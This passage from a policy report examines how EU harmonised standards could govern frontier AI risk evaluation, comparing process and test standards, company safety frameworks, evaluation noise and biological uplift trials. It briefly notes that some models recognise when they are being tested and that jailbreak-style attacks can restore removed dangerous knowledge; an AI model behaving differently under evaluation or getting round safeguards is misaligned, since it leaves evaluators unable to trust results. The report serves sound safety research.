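That plan would be quick, but the companies would write the first draft, and later contributors may find it hard to move away from the companies' assumptions. If the draft adopted OpenAI's idea of marginal risk and used models already on the market as the baseline, each new model could look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk kept growing. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues for shared formats for reporting AI risks, but acknowledges that established companies can capture standards and use them to keep out competitors. It recommends open procedures and modular standards that committees can update one part at a time.

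People outside the companies also have a stake in the text. James Gealy, the second-named author of the Oxford comparison, works for SaferAI, a non-profit that also scores companies' safety frameworks. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*, he co-edits the European standard on AI risk management and leads preparatory work on a standard for the safety of AI models. Involving someone who knows both kinds of document is useful, but it also means that a few people can have a large influence on the text. Outsiders need to see who proposed what, and at present they may not be able to. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent.

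Consensus rules offer some protection, since a company cannot easily push its method through against sustained opposition. But they also let companies block clauses they dislike, so the committee may end up with wording loose enough to fit what every company already does. Pouget and Zuhdi found that many AI standards concentrate on governance and stay vague about technical requirements. A standard this loose would avoid locking in any company's test but would not make results comparable. It might also provide little legal certainty because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, a vague link between a standard's clauses and the law weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely.

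## The case for standardising the process and leaving the tests to faster bodies

A committee that writes precise tests may lock in the wrong ones, and a committee that writes loose ones settles very little. Some researchers would avoid this choice by dividing the work. Standards bodies would write down how a company must manage risk, which changes slowly, and organisations that can work faster would write the tests. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, make the fullest case for this division. (Ziosi also led the Oxford comparison of safety frameworks.)

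### Fifty interviews about fairness

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for rival organisations such as business consortia, or use standards in companies and governments. They chose people with different interests because committee members have a stake in their own committees. One interviewee said that some members see everything as "a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO", the global standards body. They needed interviews because there is very little public data on who drafts international standards, and none on who adopts them.

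The interviews centred on bias in large language models. Experts understand bias in older, single-purpose AI fairly well. If a program sorts job applications, for example, they can compare how often it accepts men and women and correct the difference. A language model writes text for thousands of purposes, so there may be no such rate to compare. Most existing standards assume the older kind of system, and experts have not agreed on what should replace those standards. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard, and companies update language models far more often than that.

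Interviewees also doubted that technical committees should settle questions of value. US practice treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's as a sign of discrimination. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to apply in the UK.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to consortia and government AI safety institutes. A standard might require a company to evaluate its model, for example, and a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons might supply the test. They rejected letting the newer organisations take over completely, as happened with the internet when the Internet Engineering Task Force prevailed over ISO. Internet companies had to agree on standards for their networks to connect,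 but an AI company can sell a model without any safety standard. It therefore needs outside pressure, which governments already apply through the established bodies. Roberts and Ziosi also rejected fast-track procedures, which would weaken the search for consensus and still be slower than a consortium.

They do not present fairness as a representative case. Their point about speed applies fully to catastrophic risk, because the models are the same, but their point about values applies only in part. People disagree about what fairness is, whereas hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help build a biological weapon. People do disagree about how small the chance of it doing so must be.

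Catastrophic risks are probably harder to test for than bias. Biased answers turn up every day, so researchers can check a bias test against real cases, which they cannot do with a test for engineered pandemics. If committees are not ready to write tests for bias in language models, they are even less ready to write them for weapons risks. The interviewees' complaint that few companies adopt international AI standards matters least here, because companies have a legal reason to follow a harmonised standard.

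### What a process standard contains

A performance standard specifies a required result, such as the weight a ladder must hold, while a process standard specifies steps an organisation must carry out and document.

ISO 31000 is the most general of the well-known examples. It advises organisations to go through the usual stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, then monitor the results and keep records. Because it contains only advice, auditors cannot certify anyone against it, and it could not give a presumption of conformity.

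ISO 14971 requires similar steps of medical device manufacturers that choose to follow it. The maker of an insulin pump must work out how patients could misuse the pump, list hazards such as an overdose, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the estimates with criteria chosen in advance. It must try to reduce risk first through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings. It must check that each measure works, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep collecting information after the pump is on sale. ISO 14971 does not say how much risk is acceptable or how to test a pump. Separate standards for particular devices cover much of that. Medicine therefore already divides the work in roughly the way Roberts and Ziosi propose, although established standards bodies write the detailed standards too.

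ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, not products. It requires a company that builds or uses AI to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, select controls and explain any it leaves out, audit itself and correct faults. Outside auditors can certify the company. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic among the standard's early users.

### Why the Commission wanted its own quality management standard

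The Commission asked for a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act have different aims. A recruitment firm that follows ISO/IEC 42001 might see a biased hiring tool mainly as a threat to its reputation, while the Act is concerned with the applicants the tool turns away. The Commission's current request for AI Act standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), allows committees to build on international standards only where these are consistent with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. European bodies may still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary standard. Their consultation on it ended in February, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation, but they do not intend it to give a presumption of conformity.

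The separate standard is EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" means compliance with every duty the Act places on a provider. Some clauses cover identifying the applicable legal requirements, planning how to meet them, and giving named people the authority, resources and skills to do so. Others cover the AI system throughout its life, including design, testing, data management, suppliers, later changes, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. One annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect. Two others match the clauses with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, so a company that already follows either can reuse part of its work.

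Experts can disagree about procedures as strongly as about tests. The draft process standard failed its first vote, which closed in January 2026, and drew 1,288 comments, according to the ETUC newsletter. CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version on 12 July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The decision removes one doubt about the middle position, because the Commission has now accepted a process standard as a basis for the presumption of conformity.

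CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says companies will use the standard mainly to comply with Article 17, which covers high-risk systems, so following it gives frontier developers no presumption of conformity under Article 55. A committee could still borrow much of its structure for a frontier standard and take further material from the Code. The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 says the people responsible for risk must receive enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor could check this without knowing how to test a model.

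### Two clauses for one biological risk

Suppose a committee wants to cover the risk that a model helps someone without scientific training to produce a dangerous virus. It could draft a process clause:

> Before release, the developer shall describe how the model could give such help, choose tests that would reveal it, and justify the choice in writing. Before seeing any results, the developer shall set the threshold at which it will withhold the model or add safeguards. A reviewer from outside the development team shall examine the tests, the results and the decision.

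It could also draft a test clause:

> The developer shall ask the model the 200 questions in Annex B about problems in virology laboratories, ten times each, with web search switched on. If the average score exceeds that of trained virologists, the developer shall withhold the model or add the safeguards in Annex C.

Suppose that a year later every leading model beats the virologists on the 200 questions, and some can also plan experiments and operate laboratory software for days. The test clause treats all these models alike and doesn't cover the new ability, so the committee has to write a new annex and perhaps a new limit. The process clause can stay as it is, because it requires the developer to describe the new kind of help and find tests for it. It lasts longer because it leaves the hardest part of the work to the developer, which also affects what an auditor can find out.

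| | Process clause | Test clause |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor can check | That the developer set its limit before testing, gave reasons, obtained the review and acted on the result | That the developer ran the test correctly, and that a second run gives a similar score |
| What can still be wrong when the developer complies | The tests may be too weak to reveal the danger | The score may say little about real danger |
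| Comparing two developers | Difficult, since each chooses its own tests and limit | Easy, since both take the same test |

### When a developer follows every step and the risk stays high

A developer could satisfy the process clause with poor tests. It might choose an easy quiz, set a limit that no current model comes near, defend both choices in a few careful pages and find a sympathetic reviewer in another department. The auditor would find every document in order, even if the model could still coach an amateur. If the clause were part of a harmonised standard that claimed to cover model evaluation, the developer would also have the presumption of conformity. The Joint Research Centre warns that requirements that are too abstract or open become counterproductive. For high-risk systems, it wants companies to show through tests, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safeguards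 work.

Requiring "state-of-the-art" tests would not help much. The Code uses the phrase to mean the forefront of research, while the Commission's 2025 request uses it to mean consolidated knowledge that people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Much of the testing for dangerous abilities is still experimental, so a developer could read the phrase in a harmonised standard as asking for less than the Code does, or argue that no state of the art exists yet.

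Supporters of process standards can answer that a developer should have to argue that its model is safe as well as show that it followed the steps. In a safety case, also called an assurance case, the developer makes a claim, such as that the model cannot teach an amateur to grow a dangerous virus, then gives the evidence and states what risk remains. Bisconti and Galisai recommend such cases for AI systems in general and want companies to update them whenever they retrain the model or its conditions of use change. An auditor could then challenge a weak step in the argument, such as using a written quiz as evidence of skill at the bench. But safety cases need a shared template and vocabulary, which Bisconti and Galisai expect to take time and repeated trials across many products. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so that experience will accumulate slowly. The auditor would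 also need to know enough virology to notice what the developer had left out.

The standard could also define what counts as a good justification. The Joint Research Centre suggests this approach for the accuracy of high-risk systems, because no standard can list the right metric for every product. Providers would choose their own metrics and thresholds and show that they are appropriate. For the virus example, the standard could require evidence that trained virologists do much better on the test than beginners, and that further elicitation barely changes the model's score. That would exclude many uninformative tests. It would not settle how high a score is too high, so two developers could still justify very different limits.

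A harmonised standard could name an outside specification, such as a safety institute's virology test, so that every developer used the same test and the institute could improve it, but EU rules make this awkward. Adam Leon Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* quotes the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, which says that where a harmonised standard makes another standard compulsory, following that other standard counts towards compliance. The Commission's 2025 request is stricter and does not allow a clause that only refers to another standard to be presented as covering the legal requirements which that standard addresses. If the Commission applied the same rule to frontier models, developers would get a presumption of conformity for their process but not for their tests. The Commission could then still challenge a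 bad test freely, but developers would lack legal certainty on the duty they find hardest to interpret. Smith notes that the draft of EN 18286 avoids compulsory references.

Someone also has to write the outside specifications. The Frontier Model Forum consists of companies whose own models would be tested. Government institutes are more independent, but Roberts and Ziosi found that their links with the standards bodies appeared weak. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, look to the insurance industry instead. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and Trout and colleagues want similar organisations to maintain detailed standards for AI agents and accredit the auditors who apply them. Trout has a commercial interest in the plan because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Insurers have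 good reason to want tests that predict losses, since they pay when the tests are wrong. But Trout and colleagues expect that ordinary insurance will not be enough for the largest catastrophes, including biological attacks, and that governments may have to cover part of the loss. Insurers would then have less reason to pay for good tests of the risks that Article 55 is mainly about.

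## How a test result becomes a judgement of risk

A process standard would leave each developer to justify its own tests and limits. How convincing that justification can be depends on the reasoning from a test score to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. That reasoning follows the usual stages of risk management, from choosing which risks to assess to judging the risk that remains after safeguards.

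Few people in the field dispute this sequence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks and describes what the frameworks have in common. However, people disagree about how to carry out the steps.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts the difficulties into three classes. Some exist because researchers do not know the answer or disagree about it. Others exist because AI companies work differently from older safety-critical industries, or because those industries' methods do not fit AI. In the rest, people broadly know what to do, but companies do it badly or not at all. The table gives examples.

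| Class | Identification | Analysis | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scientific consensus | How well safeguards work in real use | How to keep tests valid as models improve; how well tests predict real harm | How to remove dangerous knowledge from a model for good |
| Conflict with established risk management | How to find hazards that have no precedent | How to combine tests, usage data and incident reports into one estimate | How to weigh partial evidence that a model resists attack |
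| Poor implementation | Companies study what a model can do and neglect how people will use it | Outside assessors often depend on the companies they assess | Incident reports rarely lead to corrective action |

### What twelve companies have promised

For SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. Each score runs from 0 percent, when the framework does not mention the subject, to 100 percent, when its treatment is exemplary. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four parts with equal weight:

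| Part | Median score | Highest score | Score for combining the best provisions of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Mitigation | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column matters most for standards. A committee writing rules on governance could take a good deal from what at least one company already promises, but it would find much less to copy for rules on analysis and evaluation.

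Stelling and colleagues assume that a good AI framework should look like one from aviation or nuclear power, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. They scored what companies wrote, and some companies may do more or less than they promise. A company could get credit for a threshold that is far too high, because the scores mostly depend on whether a commitment exists. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third.

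The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI revised its ratings in July 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies using a panel of seven outside experts, with SaferAI's indicators for the part on safety frameworks. Anthropic came first with a B-, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C. The main weakness was still that companies rarely expressed their thresholds as numbers.

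### Choosing the risks and modelling the harm

Most companies watch for two to four kinds of risk, from much the same list as the Code's four. They have no agreed way of finding risks outside that list, and no company in SaferAI's study scored above 10 percent for a process to find new kinds of risk. In the chemical industry, engineers go through a process part by part and ask what would happen if there were "no", "more" or "less" of something, such as pressure. This works because a plant has a fixed design and a known purpose, whereas a frontier model has no single purpose. Records of past incidents help only a little, because databases rely mostly on voluntary reports and favour events that attracted publicity.

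Once a company has chosen a risk, it needs a risk model, which describes the steps that would lead to the harm. For example, a criminal group might use an AI model to collect email addresses at small firms, write convincing messages to their staff and produce software that locks the firms' files. The risk model shows which steps AI makes easier, and so what to test. Stelling and colleagues found concrete scenarios in only two frameworks, Meta's and xAI's. No company published a probability or severity for its scenarios.

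### Running the test

Developers broadly accept that testers should try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and the Code requires it. But they have not agreed how to tell when testers have tried hard enough. Tests often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have. OpenAI scored 90 percent for explaining how it elicits its models' capabilities, while five of the twelve companies scored zero. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes a low test score harder to trust.

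Chance also affects the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested six configurations of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, ten times each on 500 programming problems. The scores varied even at a "temperature" of zero, a setting that should make a model give the same answer every time. Runs diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agents then followed quite different strategies. Companies and researchers normally report a single run.

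From the same experiment, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it takes about 9 runs to detect an improvement of two percentage points and about 36 to detect an improvement of one point. Under the Code, a "similarly safe" model may score no more than negligibly higher than an earlier model. If "negligibly" means one point, a single run of each model cannot show that a developer meets this condition. Tests of dangerous abilities may vary more or less than programming tests do, but developers could measure this.

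Repeating a test will not remove differences in how two teams set it up. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites work in which configuration choices alone reversed the ranking of two models. It lists what a second team would need to know: the exact model version, the sampling settings, the rules for retrying failed requests, the software that reads and grades the answers, and the raw outputs. A standard could require developers to record all of this now, along with the spread between runs that Bisconti and Galisai want reported, without waiting for researchers to agree on what the scores mean.

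### One score, four judgements

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks with one attempt at each. Four developers could interpret the result in these ways:

| Developer | Figure it uses | Threshold | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, as measured | 50% | Below the threshold |
| B | 30%, as measured | 25% | Above the threshold |
| C | 83%, assuming an attacker tries each task five times | 50% | Above the threshold |
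| D | 2 points more than a rival's model, which scored 28% | A "meaningful" increase over models already available | Below the threshold |

C's figure assumes that the model has a 30 percent chance on every task and that the attempts are independent. The chance of failing all five attempts is then 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. But the model might always solve the same 30 tasks and never the others. Five attempts would then still give 30 percent, and C would agree with A. A single run cannot distinguish these cases. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between attempts at one task from differences between tasks.

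D's comparison is also weak because of sampling error. If the 100 tasks are a sample of the hacking tasks that matter, a score of 30 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a two-point difference means very little.

Thresholds vary because nobody has worked out what score corresponds to what harm. Companies compare models with human experts, their own earlier models, competitors' models or the world before AI. Safety regulators in other fields also compare new products with existing ones. European transport rules, for instance, require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, but transport regulators know the accident records of the systems they use for comparison.

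None of the four developers has estimated risk as the AI Act defines it, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt 200 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs €2 million. The expected damage is €20 million a year. One expert thinks a model with a given test score would raise the success rate to 6 percent, which adds €4 million. Another thinks the same model would raise the rate to 10 percent and attract 100 more attempts, which adds €40 million. The experts agree about the test result, but their estimates of the added damage differ by a factor of ten.

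Researchers are trying to narrow this gap. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), co-written by Murray of the SaferAI study, sets out six steps for turning a scenario into a numerical estimate of risk. The modeller breaks the scenario into events, estimates the harm without AI, and uses benchmark scores to estimate how much AI changes the probability of each event. If the risk model predicts ten times more damage and actual damage does not rise, the modeller knows the model needs revising. This check works for common crimes such as fraud, but not for engineered pandemics, because nobody can wait for enough of them to make the comparison.

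*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The numbers came from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Because such panels do not scale well, the researchers also tried using language models in place of the experts. They call their results tentative. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) extends the idea by proposing expected harm as the common measure for cyber and biological misuse, so that outsiders could compare companies' thresholds. This is probably the best candidate for a shared method, but companies have not adopted it. No company in SaferAI's study stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

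### Deciding how much risk to accept

Companies have begun to define severe harm, but their figures differ widely. Anthropic's compliance framework gives the example of more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the definition in California law. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

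These figures also leave out how likely the harm may be. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the regulator sets the limit for catastrophic failures, whereas frontier developers set their own limits. They also haven't settled how to combine risks, for example whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

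Companies have moved further from a firm rule on what to do when a risk is too high. Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the company's argument that the risk depends on what all developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for risk reports and external review. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

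Anthropic's argument reasonably describes its incentives, but it weakens the case for waiting until practice settles. Companies under competitive pressure may settle on weak rules or keep changing them, so a regulator has little reason to expect that more time will produce a consensus on this step worth putting in a standard.

### Adding safeguards and judging what is left

Older standards such as ISO 14971 rank a safer design above alarms and warnings. The nearest equivalent for AI models is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that this works better for complex knowledge, such as advanced science, than for simple tendencies, such as abusive language. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, but determined users can often bring it back with clever prompts or further training. In one public competition, people produced more than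 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

The remaining risk is hard to judge from a test of one filter, because it also depends on how the safeguards work together and how persistent the attackers are. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes accounts after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls below 10 percent, unless the attacker opens new accounts.

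SaferAI's results show that few companies have reached this point. None scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. For safeguards against loss of control, the median score was 6 percent. Some companies did better on protection against model theft. Amazon scored 74 percent, partly for naming specific encryption standards, but two companies scored zero.

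### Which problems a standard could fix

A standard could help most with poor implementation. It could require every company to state its baseline and describe how it expects people to use and misuse the model, and it could stop companies from blocking publication of critical outside assessments. It could not pay for independent assessors, so regulators or public funding would have to cover that.

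How to resolve a conflict with established risk management depends on its cause. Some conflicts arise because companies have departed from older practice, as when they compare a capability score with a threshold without estimating the probability of harm. A committee could require the estimate, and the AI Act's definition of risk would support it. Companies would still disagree about the numbers, but they would have to show their assumptions, and the AI Office could see whether two companies disagreed about the model or about the attackers. Other conflicts arise because the older methods do not fit. Frontier AI has no accident record, so if a committee required a full set of failure probabilities, companies would have to invent most of them.

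Where researchers lack consensus, writing a standard cannot supply the missing knowledge. A standard could oblige testers to report what they could not measure, but if it required tests to reliably predict real harm, nobody could yet comply for most of these risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* classifies only about a fifth of its 39 problems as lacking scientific consensus, nearly a third as failures of implementation and nearly half as conflicts with established methods. These proportions are a rough guide, because the paper warns that an area with few listed problems may be too poorly understood to describe. But most of the problems without scientific consensus fall in the analysis stage, for which Article 55 calls for standardised protocols.

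## Measuring biological and chemical risk

AI companies agree more about biological weapons than about any other severe risk from their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the thresholds of six of the industry group's members, and much the same question lies behind all of them. Could the model significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have? Most of the thresholds cover chemical weapons too, though the largest public experiments have been in biology. In May 2025 the companies' main thresholds differed in these ways:

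| Company | Who gets the help | How much help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift" | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | Someone with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | A "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties | None given |
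| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Other public research or tools |
| Microsoft | Someone with a science education, or an expert | "Meaningful uplift" | None given |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |

None of the companies gives a figure for how much help is "significant", and the Forum accepts that each has to use its own judgement. The baseline, shown in the last column, matters just as much. One that moves with the market, as in OpenAI's idea of marginal risk, can hide a growing danger, but the Forum warns that a fixed one may become too rigid as the world changes.

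### What each kind of test leaves out

Question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, are the easiest tests to repeat. They used to be useful for ruling out danger, since a model that knew less than biologists was unlikely to replace one. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. Luca Righetti argues in a post for METR (2026) that benchmarks alone are no longer enough because models now beat experts on most of them.

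Newer benchmarks are closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one check outside the benchmark, a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, because the tidy charts in scientific papers leave out much of the ambiguity of laboratory work.

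Even these tests leave out the person using the model. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer and may lack the manual skill to follow a right one. Safeguards can also distort the scores. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, combines several benchmarks into one index. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below their predecessors because they refuse risky questions. A reader who didn't know the safeguards were on could mistake the refusals for a lack of capability.

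In expert red-teaming, biologists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful its answers would be. The Forum considers this a good way to test whether a model can generate or assess ideas for biological threats. But there is usually no comparison group, so the exercise shows what help the model can provide but not how much difference that help makes. Experts may also fill in gaps that would stop a novice. Other experts might judge the same answers differently, and companies have good reason to keep the most worrying answers secret.

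An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with people who don't, so it comes closest to measuring what the companies' thresholds describe. Its results apply mainly to people like the participants, with similar skill in using the model. Few researchers had run such a study in a real laboratory before 2025, and the existing studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

### The Active Site trial

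The largest such study took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

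The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

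Four people in the language-model group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

With only nine completions, the trial is compatible with very different effects. The interval includes the possibility that the models cut a novice's chance of finishing to a quarter, and that they multiplied it by 2.6. If two more people in the language-model group had finished, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2, and the models would have appeared to help slightly.

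The researchers sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the language-model group would finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have meant nine or ten completions in the language-model group instead of the four observed. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

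Whether the trial rules out "significant uplift" from the models of mid-2025 therefore depends on a definition the companies have not supplied. If the term means making a novice five times as likely to succeed, the trial makes that very unlikely for these models under these conditions. If it means twice as likely, the question is still open. The researchers found no "significant difference", but this does not settle the question, because in statistics "significant" describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce, whatever its size.

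The language models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and the estimate is for a single task, so it is weak evidence about completing a whole project.

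Participants' habits also make the result harder to interpret. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and 40 percent of the language-model group never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Training people to use AI well might produce a larger effect, but this trial gives no direct evidence of how much larger.

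### What newer models might change

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which funds pandemic prevention, paid for the Active Site trial. They advised on the design but had no authority over it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so a committee wanting current evidence would have to extrapolate from results for models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and suggests that the trial has quickly become outdated. In the DNA-assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before starting the lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29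 had used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the lab work could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, about twice what the original count implied.

Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill may therefore have started with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they expect newer models to help novices more. That is plausible, but people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway.

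Models of about the same age helped far more when novices worked entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

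The study was much smaller than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with a science background and programming skills typically did one task each. The lower end of the interval is still well above one, so the small sample alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the novices look better by comparison, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

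Although their headline results seem to conflict, both studies suggest that novices could not get information the models could have provided. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who used the same models. In Active Site's trial, novices often failed to get correct advice on a step that needed no laboratory skill. If that explanation is right, uplift could rise when interfaces improve or novices gain experience with AI, even if the models stay the same.

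### Making the results comparable

Developers' reports to the AI Office are hard to compare, partly because companies use different tests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ between companies. It also finds that companies have mostly tested the versions they sell to the general public. They have given less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, which can give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

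A reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks already exists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and produced a checklist and a three-page template. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 45 percent on a biology test, "below expert level". Under STREAM it would also have to answer questions like these:

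- What threat does the test relate to, and what score would have indicated danger?
- How many questions were there, and who or what marked the answers?
- Which version of the model did the company test, with which safeguards switched on and how much elicitation?
- How many times did it run the test, and how much did the scores vary?
- Who were the experts, and did they take the test under the same conditions?
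- How long did the company have to interpret the results before release?

A committee could turn most of this list into requirements now, because an auditor can check the answers without agreeing with the company about the risk. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the checklist covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could answer every question properly about a test that was far too easy. The main checklist covers benchmarks, and the guidance on uplift studies is only preliminary.

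Publishing too much detail could help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that companies publish their main findings and study limitations, share full threat scenarios with trusted experts and agencies, and keep specific weaknesses of a model private. The Forum's experts could not agree on whether companies should publish their elicitation techniques, so the Forum recommends sharing these only with the trusted group. Under STREAM, a company may leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

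A European committee would find this easier to settle than the Forum did, because developers that follow the Code already send their model reports to the AI Office. The committee could require full details in those reports and a shorter version for the public.

Baselines could also be standardised. Forecasters expected 12 percent of the internet group in the Active Site trial to finish, but only about half as many did, so companies should measure what novices can do without AI rather than guess. A standard could specify the novices' training, time and permitted resources. It could also set a reference year, much as statisticians choose a base year for measuring inflation. The year would be partly arbitrary but the same for everyone. However, an AI-free internet is already hard to recreate. Active Site needed firewalls, and four people in its internet group still reported using AI occasionally.

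### Comparing safeguards

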